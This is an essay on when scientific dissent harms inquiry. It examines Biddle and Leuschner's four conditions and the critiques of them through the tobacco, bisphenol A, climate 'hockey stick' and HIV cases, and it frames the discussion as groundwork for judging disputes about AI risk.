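# When dissent harms inquiry: the proposed criteria and their application to disputes about AI risk

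## Dissent in science and the case for a criterion

In the philosophy of science, dissent means objecting to a particular conclusion, especially a widely held one (Biddle and Leuschner 2015, *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*). A lone researcher who doubts a colleague's result is dissenting, and so is a company that pays for studies questioning the dangers of its own product. Nearly all philosophers of science regard dissent as good for science. Biddle and Leuschner agree that it usually is, but they think some of it impedes the production of knowledge, and they proposed four conditions for recognising such *detrimental dissent*. De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2018), in *The Fight Against Doubt*, hold that no criterion proposed so far works. The disagreement matters outside philosophy because people already decide which dissenters are worth hearing and which waste everyone's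 time, whether or not they have a good test.

### Why philosophers value dissent

Karl Popper took the strongest position in favor of dissent. He held that a scientist's only job in the pursuit of knowledge is to try to refute hypotheses, so agreement among scientists is a reason for suspicion. Most other accounts give consensus some useful role but still hold that theories improve through criticism. *Scientific dissent and public policy* (de Melo-Martín and Intemann, 2012) lists practical benefits of disagreement. Disagreement exposes unjustified assumptions, faulty methods and bad reasoning, and it prompts people to develop rival hypotheses and models.

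Sometimes the dissenter is right. Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, mentions Copernicus's model of the planets, Marshall and Warren's theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, and Shechtman's theory of quasiperiodic crystals, all of which began as marginal views and became the consensus. These cases are a weaker argument for tolerating dissent than they seem, because anyone with a rejected theory can claim to be the next Copernicus. A better argument is that even a mistaken objection can expose a weak point in an accepted theory, so that its defenders have to repair the theory or find better evidence for it.

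The early dispute over smoking is a good example. Koch's postulates, the older rules for proving that a germ causes a disease, required an investigator to isolate a parasite and produce the disease in the laboratory. They were little use for a slow disease with an environmental cause, so during the 1950s public health scientists argued about what should count as proof instead. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) recounts how criteria from those arguments went into the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Epidemiologists still use essentially the same criteria. Much of the 1964 report's discussion of lung cancer answers specific criticisms. The critics were wrong about lung cancer, but epidemiology is probably better for having had to answer them.

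### The tobacco industry's denial

The same dispute is the standard example of dissent that does harm. Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published on the association between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and a 1950 article in a leading American medical journal confirmed it. By late 1953 the popular press was spreading the findings. On 14 December the heads of almost every major American cigarette manufacturer met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and, according to *Conspiring to Fight Science*, agreed to fight the evidence together through public relations. John W. Hill, who ran a public relations company, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. This led to the Tobacco Industry Research Committee of 1954. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes its strategy as amplifying the people who doubted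 the link, partly by funding research. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, calls this the creation of a scientific controversy. The phrase "Doubt is our product" appears in a 1969 proposal in the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson.

Meanwhile the evidence had accumulated. In 1957 a study group with members from the American Cancer Society, the National Cancer Institute and two heart organisations judged the causal link proven beyond reasonable doubt. Two years later a team of leading epidemiologists and statisticians went through the critics' objections in detail. They granted that more research was possible but rejected the idea that nobody may assess the evidence until all of it is in. Their point suggests a rough definition of a *warranted conclusion* as a claim that the available evidence supports well enough for a research community to treat it as settled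 but open to revision.

The Surgeon General's committee of 1964 was hard to accuse of bias. Its ten members came from a list of about 150 physicians and scientists who had taken no public position on smoking, and the Tobacco Institute, an industry body, could veto any name. The committee had 24 studies comparing lung cancer patients with other people and seven that followed smokers and non-smokers over time. All 31 found an association between smoking and lung cancer, and in the seven follow-up studies combined, smokers died of lung cancer at nearly eleven times the rate of non-smokers. The committee declined to conclude that smoking causes cancer of the bladder or the oesophagus, because the evidence was weaker. Later research established both links. In 1964 it was therefore reasonable to doubt the bladder link, which was still an open question, but doubting the lung link meant dissenting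 from a warranted conclusion.

Miller dates the industry's denial from the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found the major companies liable for civil racketeering. She found that they had jointly denied a link which they recognised in their own internal documents, according to excerpts published by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. She ordered them to publish corrective statements, which ran in 2017 and 2018 after years of appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

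The tobacco industry's dissent harmed public health first of all, because people went on smoking and governments acted late. Harm to knowledge is a separate charge, and the tobacco case supports it less clearly. Biddle and Leuschner argue that dissent can slow research by forcing scientists to answer the same bad objections repeatedly, and by frightening them away from certain topics or from stating their conclusions as firmly as they think right. Scientists studying smoking certainly did have to answer some bad objections repeatedly. But the industry mainly succeeded in keeping the public in doubt after researchers had settled the question. By 1982, when the Surgeon General reported on cancer again, scientists in the field were no longer arguing about whether smoking causes lung cancer. They were studying its effects on non-smokers, low-tar cigarettes and ways of helping people to quit.

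Critics can also be wrongly accused of serving the industry. Siegel's *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of secondhand smoke* describes what happened when he criticised anti-smoking groups for inaccurate scientific claims. He had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. He says that people in the movement called him a traitor and accused him of taking tobacco money, and that a leading discussion list expelled him. This is only his side of the story, but a movement that has spent decades fighting manufactured doubt is easily tempted to see it everywhere. A criterion has to protect people like Siegel as well as identify people like Hill.

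### Inductive risk and the two kinds of error

The tobacco companies could always reply that the evidence was not yet strong enough. Judging that reply requires knowing how strong the evidence must be, and most of the later literature starts from the philosopher Richard Rudner's answer in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

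We demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, because people die if we are wrong. A modest sample is enough to accept that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake lets through only a few bad buckles. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists demanded, before the first atomic detonation, for the hypothesis that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever put the question to themselves in that form.

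The obvious objection is that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can let others decide whether that is enough. Rudner answered that to report a probability of, say, 0.9 is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so the scientist must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to attack the argument as it stood, though she defends its conclusion on other grounds. Judging dissent requires only the weaker point that somebody has to decide whether to act on the hypothesis, and that person has to set a threshold, whether or not setting it is part of science.

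*Inductive risk* is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, together with the consequences that follow. Whether an error counts as accepting or rejecting depends on how the hypothesis is worded. Wrongly accepting that a drug is safe, for example, is the same mistake as wrongly rejecting the claim that it is toxic. The terms *false alarm* and *missed danger* avoid this problem. A false alarm is accepting that a danger exists when it does not, and a missed danger is rejecting or ignoring a danger that is real.

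With a fixed amount of data, a test that is stricter about false alarms will miss more real dangers. The two errors also tend to hurt different people. *Producer risks* are the harms from error that fall mainly on those who make and sell a product, and *public risks* are those that fall mainly on everyone else. If toxicologists wrongly condemn a chemical, its manufacturers lose money, but if they wrongly clear it, the people exposed to it get ill.

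Research communities, rather than individual scientists, usually settle this trade-off. They do so through *conventional standards*, shared rules of method that limit how likely results are to be wrong in each direction. The best known is the five per cent significance level. When a substance has no effect, a test at that level will still report an effect about one time in twenty. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook to the effect that there is nothing sacred about such numbers. They are useful because people share them. As Miller explains, following the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, shared standards let a scientist estimate from the procedure alone how far to trust a result, without knowing the person who produced it.

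Wilholt's own example is bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human oestrogen. Biddle and Leuschner report that 90 per cent of the government-funded studies of low-dose exposure found an association with harm, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which made missing a danger much more likely. An expert group convened by the US National Toxicology Program had explicitly stated that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of agent under study. On Wilholt's view, breaking a shared rule like this in the direction of a wanted result makes research biased, and not merely influenced by values about how to balance errors.

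Two cautions apply. Elliott notes in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* that some commentators think the wider dispute over chemicals of this type is too complex for anyone to dismiss the dissenters out of hand. Interested parties can also try to write the standards. Ong and Glantz (2001) found in *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* that Philip Morris promoted its own version of good epidemiological practice while attacking the evidence on secondhand smoke as "junk science".

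### Three questions to keep apart

People arguing about dissenters tend to conflate whether the dissenting claim is false, whether the research behind it is bad, and whether the dissent impedes inquiry. These questions can have different answers in the same case.

Someone who insisted in 1964, on the strength of a sloppy survey, that smoking causes bladder cancer would have been right despite the bad research. A competent critic of the lung cancer evidence in the early 1950s was wrong but may have helped inquiry. Biddle and Leuschner describe someone who uses shoddy methods to attack Einstein's result that whether two events are simultaneous depends on the observer. The work is bad science, but it doesn't impede research, because no industry stands to lose money over simultaneity, no legislature will summon physicists to defend it, and physicists can ignore the paper and get on with their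 work. Biddle and Leuschner even allow that low-quality research can be useful when it provokes a good discussion.

Whether dissent impedes inquiry therefore depends partly on things outside the research: who spreads it, who has a stake in it, and whether scientists can safely leave it unanswered. It also follows that calling dissent detrimental is not evidence against the dissenter's claim, which would still have to be refuted on its merits.

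### Who needs a criterion

Unlike historians, most people who have to deal with dissent must make decisions before they know how the dispute will turn out, and those decisions vary.

A researcher has limited time and must choose which objections to answer. The epidemiologists of 1959 were right to answer their critics at length, but that does not mean they had to give the same answer every year afterwards. An official must choose whom to rely on before the dispute is over, and Miller designed his criterion mainly for officials. An editor decides what to publish, and several journals have settled for a simple rule about funding. According to Tobacco in Australia, *PLOS Medicine* has refused work funded by the tobacco industry since 2010 and the *BMJ* since 2013. This rule is easy to apply, but it excludes good industry research along with bad and does not cover unpaid dissenters. A funder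 has the hardest task, because the research has not been done yet and only the plan can be judged.

Excluding too much dissent can also do harm. Elliott cites commentators who think that journalists, early in the COVID pandemic, were so intent on reporting a scientific consensus about the origin of the virus that they missed the weaknesses in that consensus. He suspects this happened partly because people had criticized journalists for giving too much room to illegitimate dissent on climate change.

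### Dissent about AI risk

Disputes about the dangers of artificial intelligence include dissenters on both sides. *Sceptics of AI risk* hold that catastrophic risk from AI is negligible, baseless or too speculative to guide policy. *Pessimists about AI risk* hold that the prevailing view among experts, developers or governments understates the danger. These labels refer only to what people claim, not to their motives or the quality of their work. Either group could be right. Whether someone counts as a dissenter depends on whose view one treats as prevailing, since a claim that is unusual in a government ministry may be ordinary in a research laboratory.

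A reader who has to judge such a dispute can take it in this order:

1. Set out the test, which means Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions, the objections to them and the proposed repairs.
2. Write down the exact conclusion that the dissenter rejects, and establish whether it is warranted.
3. Work out who would bear the cost of a false alarm and who would bear the cost of a missed danger.
4. Apply the test to particular sceptics and the research they rely on.
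5. Apply it to particular pessimists in the same way.
6. Compare the two sets of judgements and look for places where one side got easier treatment.
7. Only then decide what to do about any dissent that fails.

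## Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions

In February 2007 newspapers reported that the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, was offering scientists $10,000 to dispute the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Biddle and Leuschner's 2015 paper starts from this offer. Most people sense that something is wrong with it, but it is hard to say what. Biddle and Leuschner propose four conditions about the research itself and about who gets hurt if it is mistaken, and they reject the more obvious answers, which concern the motives of the people involved.

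### Why motive is a poor test

Biddle and Leuschner describe AEI's offer as a payment for results that contradict the IPCC, and the press described it similarly. The Mail & Guardian's *Scientists offered cash to dispute climate study* (2007) said the money was for articles emphasising the report's shortcomings. The letter itself was milder. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, in *Did AEI Seek to Buy Climate Scientists?* (2007), printed the version that AEI sent in July 2006 to Steve Schroeder, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University. The letter made AEI's opinion clear by accusing the IPCC of resisting reasonable criticism. But it asked for an essay on which parts of climate modelling had predicted well and which had not, and it did not make the fee depend on the answer. AEI's president, Christopher DeMuth, said that his colleagues had approached scholars with a range of views.

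Biddle and Leuschner's argument is therefore easier to follow in a purer case, where a sponsor pays for only one answer. They argue that even this is not wrong in itself, because scientists often aim at particular answers. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued that researchers usually work within a paradigm, a shared framework from which they predict roughly how an experiment should come out. When it comes out differently, they suspect their own equipment or skill before they suspect the framework. The philosopher Imre Lakatos similarly thought that a research programme needs rules about which paths to pursue and which to avoid, or researchers would get lost among anomalies. Climate science has a framework of this kind. If wanting a particular result made research harmful, the work of most climate scientists would be harmful, as well as that of their critics.

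A financial or political stake doesn't settle the matter either. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1993 that a community of scientists with mixed motives can do better than a community of pure truth-seekers. Pure truth-seekers would tend to crowd into whichever approach looked most promising. Someone who also wants credit for making a discovery first has a reason to try an approach with fewer rivals, so the community explores more possibilities.

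Kitcher's argument only covers people who want the truth as well as the reward. Biddle and Leuschner think it plausible that dissent is detrimental when it comes from people who care only about political or economic gain, since nothing stops such people from choosing methods and interpreting data to suit the answer they want. They call this the *depraved motivations account*, but they find it of little use because it leaves out everyone who sincerely believes that humans are not warming the planet. Sincere dissenters can waste as much of a scientist's time as paid ones. Biddle and Leuschner cite psychological research suggesting that a tendency to believe conspiracy theories explains some climate scepticism.

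The account is also very hard to apply, because it requires showing that a scientist had little or no interest in the truth. The tobacco companies' internal documents eventually provided evidence of what the companies believed, but only decades after officials and researchers had needed it. Critics also have difficulty answering accusations of bad motives, which are easy to make, as Siegel found when he criticised his own allies.

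### The conditions

Biddle and Leuschner's alternative, the *inductive risk account*, does not require anyone to read minds. Dissent from a hypothesis H is detrimental if all four of these conditions hold:

1. "The non-epistemic consequences of wrongly rejecting H are likely to be severe." Non-epistemic consequences are harms other than the loss of knowledge, such as illness or flooding.
2. "The dissenting research that constitutes the objection violates established conventional standards." The researchers broke a rule of method that their field shares, such as a rule about which animals to test.
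3. The same research "involves intolerance for producer risks at the expense of public risks." The researchers made choices that protect producers from a false alarm by making it likelier that the public suffers from a missed danger.
4. "Producer risks and public risks fall largely upon different parties." The people who gain from fewer false alarms are mostly not the people who would suffer from a missed danger.

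These conditions are jointly sufficient for dissent to count as detrimental, but Biddle and Leuschner do not claim that they are necessary. If a dissenter's research meets only three of them, the account leaves open whether the dissent is detrimental. For example, a harassment campaign that involves no research cannot meet the second condition, but it can still slow research down.

The first condition picks out missed dangers rather than false alarms only if H is the claim that the danger is real, such as "this chemical harms people".

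### Standards and the insensitive rats

The second condition comes from Wilholt's work on bisphenol A and addresses a problem that Rudner's argument creates. If every study has to balance false alarms against missed dangers, a chemical company can say that it merely weighs the two errors differently from a public health agency. Wilholt rejects this excuse by appealing to shared rules.

The gap between the government-funded and industry-funded results suggests that someone's methods were skewed, but it doesn't show whose. The choice of rats is better evidence of whose methods were skewed. Begley reports in *Science for Sale?* that two large industry-funded studies used the Sprague-Dawley strain. Under the toxicologists' rule, test animals should respond to positive controls, substances already known to produce the effect in question. If the rats do not react to a known oestrogen, we learn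 almost nothing from their failure to react to bisphenol A, however carefully the researchers run the experiment.

The standard is not always this easy to identify. American and European food regulators gave more weight to studies that followed "good laboratory practice", a formal code for running safety tests. Academic critics objected that the code requires neither independent replication nor the most sensitive methods available. A study could therefore follow the regulators' preferred code and still break the toxicologists' rule about animals. Official bodies have not settled on a safe level of exposure to bisphenol A either. Kulling, Mally and colleagues (2024) report that these bodies have proposed five different guidance values since 2006, which differ by a factor of 250,000, and identify choosing which studies to use as a key step in setting such a value. Using the insensitive rats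 was still a clear violation, but one can establish that some of the reassuring studies were biased and still be very unsure how dangerous bisphenol A is.

Research can meet either the second or the third condition alone. A careless researcher might break a rule in a way that makes a false alarm more likely, which would meet only the second. An industry scientist might meet only the third by breaking no rules but making every permissible choice in the producer's favour. Research that meets both conditions breaks the rules in the producer's favour. The rat example shows that we can usually judge "intolerance" from the design of the study, without asking what the researchers wanted, even though the word suggests an attitude.

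The fourth condition matters because people who bear both kinds of error have some reason to balance them sensibly. A company that profits from a chemical that makes other people ill loses little by missing the danger. In real cases, the groups who bear each kind of error often overlap. Biddle and Leuschner say that wrongly accepting human-caused climate change would mainly hurt industries that emit greenhouse gases or clear forests, while wrongly rejecting it would mainly hurt people in developing countries and future generations. They admit that the public in rich countries also benefits from those industries and would have to change how it lives, though some of the changes, such as cleaner air, would be welcome. The word "largely" in the condition allows for some overlap, but people can still disagree about how much is too much.

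As written, the conditions apply only to people who deny or play down a danger. Someone who thinks the consensus understates a danger is, if anything, too willing to impose costs on producers, so the third condition cannot hold. Such a person might still be impeding research, since the conditions are not necessary for that, but we cannot use this test to find out.

### The hockey stick graph

Biddle and Leuschner's main example concerns the "hockey stick" graph of northern hemisphere temperatures, named for its long, fairly flat line followed by a steep rise in the twentieth century. The climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a reconstruction back to the year 1400 in 1998 and extended it to 1000 a year later. Thermometer records do not go back that far, so they relied on proxies such as tree rings. The IPCC featured the graph prominently in its 2001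 report.

Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, attacked the graph twice. In 2003 they said that bad data invalidated it, but a team that re-examined the matter in 2005 found that McIntyre and McKitrick had used an incorrect version of the data set. Their second paper, also from 2005, criticised the statistics. Mann and his colleagues had many tree-ring records and fewer records of other kinds, and had used principal component analysis to condense the large sets into a few main patterns. In this method, the analyst must choose a baseline from which to measure the data and decide how many patterns to keep. McIntyre and McKitrick argued that the hockey stick appeared when the tree-ring data were centred on the twentieth century and vanished when they were centred on the average for 1400 to 1980.

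Mann replied that the warming pattern had vanished only because McIntyre and McKitrick's rule for deciding how many patterns to keep had discarded it as noise. Biddle and Leuschner say that a 2007 reanalysis by Wahl and Ammann confirmed this, and they conclude that the critics had violated a very basic standard, which is to make sure that whatever you discard is noise and not signal.

In Biddle and Leuschner's view, the case meets all four conditions. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis of human-caused climate change would have severe consequences. The research broke a standard in a way that made a finding of no unusual warming more likely, which suits industries that emit greenhouse gases. The harms of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis and of wrongly accepting it fall largely on different people.

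This reading is mostly convincing, but it switches between two hypotheses. McIntyre and McKitrick's papers attacked a reconstruction of past temperatures. The severe consequences follow from rejecting the much broader claim that human activity is warming the planet. Somebody could reject the reconstruction and still accept that claim, because the case for it did not depend on one graph. The papers therefore meet the first condition only if we consider how people used them as well as what they argued.

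Biddle and Leuschner also rely heavily on Mann's own book about the affair. A report from the US National Academy of Sciences, commissioned by the congressman Sherwood Boehlert, provided an outside check, and Biddle and Leuschner say that it vindicated the graph. The report expressed high confidence that the planet was at its warmest for 400 years and less confidence in reconstructions of temperatures before 1600, in line with the uncertainties Mann and his colleagues had acknowledged. A careful critic of the graph's earlier centuries would therefore have been working on an open question, and McIntyre and McKitrick's fault was in how they conducted their criticism.

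### Lost time

To show how dissent uses up scientists' time, Biddle and Leuschner describe how the hockey stick papers were used outside the journals. Senator James Inhofe used the 2003 paper to oppose a bill to create an emissions trading scheme. In February 2005 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an article that presented McIntyre as a fearless outsider. Joe Barton, chairman of the House energy committee, cited the article that June in a letter to Mann demanding his funding sources, computer code, data archives and a detailed account of his work for the IPCC. Barton wrongly implied that he could compel an answer, but Mann still had to get legal advice and later called the episode "a major time sink". A year later Barton held hearings based on a report in which the statistician Edward Wegman uncritically repeated McIntyre and McKitrick's conclusions.

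Biddle and Leuschner think that scientists should often ignore bad objections, but not once think tanks, newspapers and legislators have taken them up. By then the scientists' reputations are at stake, and they owe the public a reply. In her 2018 paper, *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?*, Leuschner adds that answering objections is one of the core virtues of a scientist, and that a stream of poor objections can slow scientists down partly because they have this virtue.

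There is good evidence that particular scientists lost time. Besides Mann, Biddle and Leuschner mention Ben Santer, a lead author of the IPCC's second report, who faced published attacks and then demands from McIntyre under freedom of information law. *Coping with an antagonistic climate* (2025), a wider study not specifically about climate science, found that hostility from outside the universities had drained the time and energy of researchers in Sweden and affected the research they produced. Nobody in this literature has measured how much climate research was lost, and a few famous scientists are a poor guide to a whole field. Biddle and Leuschner say that most climate scientists do not face attacks as intense as those on Mann.

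It is also unclear how much of the damage the dissenting research caused. Barton's letter took up Mann's time, but a hostile congressman might have found another pretext. In the "climategate" affair, somebody stole climate scientists' emails from a British university and published parts of them out of context. Biddle and Leuschner acknowledge that this attack did not draw on research at all. They concentrate on research because they see dissenting studies as a growing part of efforts to undermine scientific authority and postpone regulation. That seems right about the hockey stick, since Barton's committee could present its hearings as an inquiry into a scientific disagreement.

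### Fear of strong conclusions

Frightening scientists away from topics or firm conclusions is harder to prove than wasting their time, but it would be worse, because it would affect people nobody had attacked and distort what they reported.

Climate scientists had something to fear. In 2010, 250 scientists signed a letter in *Science* protesting against threats of prosecution and harassment by politicians, and some climate scientists received death threats. Biddle and Leuschner know of no evidence that the dissenting researchers were directly responsible for the threats. As evidence that the fear changed the science, they point to several studies which found that IPCC reports had consistently underestimated carbon dioxide emissions and the rise in sea level. But Brysse and colleagues, whom they cite, attribute part of this pattern to scientists' traditional preference for avoiding false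 alarms, which would exist without any sceptics, and suggest only that fear of seeming alarmist may have contributed. The other evidence is two remarks that the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway heard from colleagues. One said that scientists in IPCC discussions had avoided strong claims in case contrarians attacked them, and another said that she felt more secure with conservative estimates.

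Biddle and Leuschner say that the effect is difficult to establish definitively and needs further investigation. They claim only that there are empirical grounds for worry.

Leuschner's 2018 paper, which brings together the evidence then available, cites a work arguing that climate denial has "seeped" into science itself. The same researchers restated the argument in *Are Cops on the Science Beat?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Their example is the supposed "pause" in global warming, a term that entered the scientific literature without much statistical support. They argue that scientists might have picked it up because politicians and the media kept mentioning it, and that this can happen even to scientists who are rebutting the sceptics. This adds to the 2015 case but concerns a different mechanism, since a scientist can absorb an opponent's vocabulary without being afraid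 of anyone. The claim is also tentative, because scientists could have adopted the term for other reasons.

The best evidence that political attacks make researchers censor themselves comes from medicine. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health after critics had publicly called their grants a waste of taxpayers' money. The institutes defended every grant and withdrew no funding. Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists and collected 82 survey responses. About half of her sample said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter said they had dropped entire topics. Four said they had moved to more secure jobs.

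Dropping a topic is the harm Biddle and Leuschner have in mind, whereas rewording an application may change nothing about the research. Kempner's results are the scientists' own reports of what they did. They support the step from attack to self-censorship, but not the step from dissenting research to attack, because the attack was political, with no dissenting study behind it. *Public backlash against science communicators* (2026) notes that earlier studies found self-censorship and distraction, but also greater resilience and a stronger motivation to speak in public.

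If pressure from sceptics makes researchers fearful and therefore cautious, their published consensus may understate a danger, and people who say so are not necessarily being alarmist.

### Why the harm depends on society

None of the four conditions mentions lost time or fear, so Biddle and Leuschner have to explain why research that meets the conditions would cause either. They use the example of the shoddy attack on Einstein to do this. The attack meets the second condition as fully as the hockey stick papers do, but not the first, so nobody powerful has a reason to promote it.

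When much is at stake, by contrast, industry can pay for studies, shape their methods, and influence which results get published and how widely they spread. It can also reward researchers whose conclusions it likes and make life difficult for the others. Biddle and Leuschner don't think direct funding of studies is a significant problem in climate science, because public money pays for many of the projects. They are much more worried about the privately funded network of think tanks that finds dissenting studies and gets newspapers to discuss them favourably. A study promoted in this way gains political authority regardless of its quality.

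Biddle and Leuschner therefore accept that dissent can meet the conditions without causing harm. A society could organise science and regulate industry so that research of this kind did not spread widely and nobody used it to attack scientists. They claim that dissent which meets the conditions is *likely* to impede knowledge as things stand, which is weaker than the phrase "jointly sufficient" suggests. A paper could meet all four conditions and do no harm because nobody read it, or do harm in one country but not in another. Anyone who applies the test therefore still has to look at how the research spreads. A later critique, *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, goes further and treats skewed research and effective public dissemination as the central issue.

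On this view, the AEI offer is not necessarily wrong. Biddle and Leuschner object to it because they expect it to attract skewed research, which think tanks would then use against climate scientists. Schroeder turned the offer down for a similar reason. He told the *Washington Post* that he did not think AEI would have skewed his results, but he worried that his essay might appear alongside "off-the-wall ideas" and that people could misuse even a reasonable report.

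*Epistemic Corruption and Manufactured Doubt* (Biddle, Kidd and Leuschner 2017) extended the 2015 account from the progress of research to the character of researchers. It argues that criticism of this kind can be *epistemically corrupting*, meaning that it can create social conditions in which people are likely to develop epistemic vices. These are lasting bad habits of thought, such as dogmatism. One can imagine a scientist who has answered the same bad objection fifty times, no longer reads objections carefully, and so might miss a good one.

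## Objections to the four conditions and proposed repairs

De Melo-Martín and Intemann agree with Biddle and Leuschner that some dissent harms both science and public policy. But they deny that anyone has found a reliable way to identify it, and they do not offer a better criterion. In her book review *Vaccine Hesitancy by Maya J. Goldenberg*, de Melo-Martín (2021) explains that she and Intemann would rather ask why such dissent does so much damage, which they attribute to lost trust and inattention to values. Other philosophers have responded by repairing or replacing the four conditions.

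### What the critics want from a criterion

De Melo-Martín and Intemann want a criterion that people could use to prevent or limit harm, so it has to work before anyone knows how a dispute will end. As Miller reports, they require it to identify detrimental dissent reliably without including legitimate dissent. They worry most about condemning helpful dissent and argue that every strategy they consider carries this risk. Leuschner calls the worry reasonable but thinks somebody still has to expose manufactured dissent.

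The requirement is demanding, but "reliably" must allow some exceptions. A medical test that is sometimes wrong can still be worth using if doctors know its approximate error rate. Nobody knows the error rate of any criterion for dissent, because writers on the subject keep returning to the same few famous cases. One counterexample therefore proves little by itself, but it matters much more if it reveals a whole class of cases that the criterion gets wrong.

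The critics also define bad dissent differently, calling dissent inappropriate if it brings none of the benefits that make even mistaken dissent valuable. A worthless paper that nobody reads fits this definition but not Biddle and Leuschner's, because it doesn't harm inquiry.

### Money, bad faith and credentials

Biddle and Leuschner had already rejected tests of motive, and de Melo-Martín and Intemann add that a test of financial interest would also count against people on the mainstream side. Paul Offit, a prominent supporter of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry. Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC from 2002 to 2015, had a financial interest in alternative energy. An official who ignored everyone with a financial stake would have to ignore both men as well as the tobacco companies' scientists.

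Applying the criterion only to dissenters would exempt both men, since neither is a dissenter, but the same kind of interest would then disqualify one side and not the other. It makes more sense to treat a financial interest as a reason to look for confirmation from people who don't share it. Many researchers with no money in vaccines agree with Offit, whereas the Surgeon General's committee of 1964 did not confirm the tobacco companies' doubts.

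The historian Naomi Oreskes has defended a narrower version, in which the dissenter acts in bad faith and also stands to lose money, personally or through a sponsor, if the consensus prevails. She accepts that industry-funded research can be valuable if researchers disclose their conflicts of interest and the norms of criticism still operate. Miller objects that Oreskes's version then depends entirely on the norms of criticism.

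A rule about credentials would work no better. It would probably let through Peter Duesberg, the best-known scientist to deny that HIV causes AIDS, because he is a molecular biologist, while excluding a statistician who spotted a real mistake in a reconstruction of past temperatures. De Melo-Martín notes that in fields such as climate science and genomics, large teams combine many kinds of expertise, so it is hard to say who counts as an expert on the whole question.

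### Longino's norms of criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino describes an ideal scientific community by four norms:

1. There are publicly recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. People take up criticism, which means that they change their views in response to it or defend them.
3. Critics and defenders share some standards for judging theories.
4. Intellectual authority is equal but "tempered", so power alone does not settle an argument, though differences in knowledge still count.

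One possible criterion, drawn from the norms about uptake and shared standards, is that scientists owe a hearing only to dissenters who respond to criticism and accept some common standards.

Miller sides with de Melo-Martín and Intemann against this use of the norms. He asks who would judge whether dissenters are ignoring criticism or have a genuine concern, and when a community may stop engaging with them. For example, the biochemist Michael Behe, who argues for intelligent design, has published replies to reviews of his book in an academic journal. If any reply is enough, the norm is very easy to satisfy. If the reply has to be good, somebody must judge the scientific argument before applying the norm, and people wanted the criterion partly to avoid that.

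Kirstin Borgerson, another philosopher, has defended Longino by distinguishing the certainty we need for action from the certainty we need for knowledge. If governments acted before scientists were certain, companies would gain less by keeping scientists uncertain, and might well manufacture less doubt. But as Miller replies, a community still needs to know when it may close a question despite incessant criticism.

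It is also unclear how much the two sides have to share to meet the condition of shared standards. Almost everyone in a scientific dispute claims to respect evidence, so a standard that general excludes hardly anyone, while a very specific one can exclude the people best placed to see a mistake. De Melo-Martín and Intemann discuss how biologists influenced by sexist stereotypes described the egg as passively waiting for the sperm and overlooked its chemical activity. They were probably not consciously sexist. The description seemed plausible to them, and a critic who shared all their background assumptions would probably have missed the error too.

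The dispute over the safety of genetically modified crops raises the same problem between disciplines. Some people say the apparent consensus exists mainly among molecular biologists and scientists who work with agribusiness, and that many ecologists and agricultural scientists do not share it. If molecular biologists set the standards, an ecologist's objection can look like a failure to understand the subject.

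### Disputes about who broke the rules

Biddle and Leuschner's second condition, that the research violates conventional standards, may be less objective than it seems. De Melo-Martín and Intemann object that in many disputes the two sides accept the same rule and disagree about whether anyone has broken it. McIntyre and McKitrick, for example, could accept the rule against discarding signal as noise and insist that they had discarded noise. The two sides may also give different weight to qualities that both value in a theory.

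Miller thinks this misreads the condition, which relies on Wilholt's account of shared standards. On that account, we should ask how often a procedure makes each kind of error and whether the field tolerates those rates.

This reply is good where someone can measure the error rate. Toxicologists can check their rats with positive controls. For the temperature reconstruction, researchers could in principle put a warming pattern into artificial data and count how often a procedure discards it. Both sides could accept the result of such a test. But Miller says only that his reply works to the extent that a field has fixed its thresholds, and many conventional standards are not numerical.

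Miller himself objects that the conventional standards may be unfair. When researchers test a substance at the five per cent level, they presume it is safe and leave the burden of proof on anyone who says otherwise. He thinks we might sometimes accept a seven per cent level, or presume a substance is dangerous until someone shows it is safe. Biddle and Leuschner would not condemn a dissenter who relaxed the standard in this way to protect the public, because their third condition requires the research to favour producers. But they would miss a dissenter who followed every convention even though the conventions were unfair to the public.

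### HIV and vaccines

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, came to distrust mainstream science on AIDS, partly because he suspected the scientists of at least implicit racism. He gathered his own evidence and consulted scientists outside the mainstream. Those who deny that HIV causes AIDS claim that the drugs given to patients cause the symptoms, and Mbeki made their view a basis for public health policy. De Melo-Martín and Intemann attribute 330,000 avoidable deaths of South Africans to this episode.

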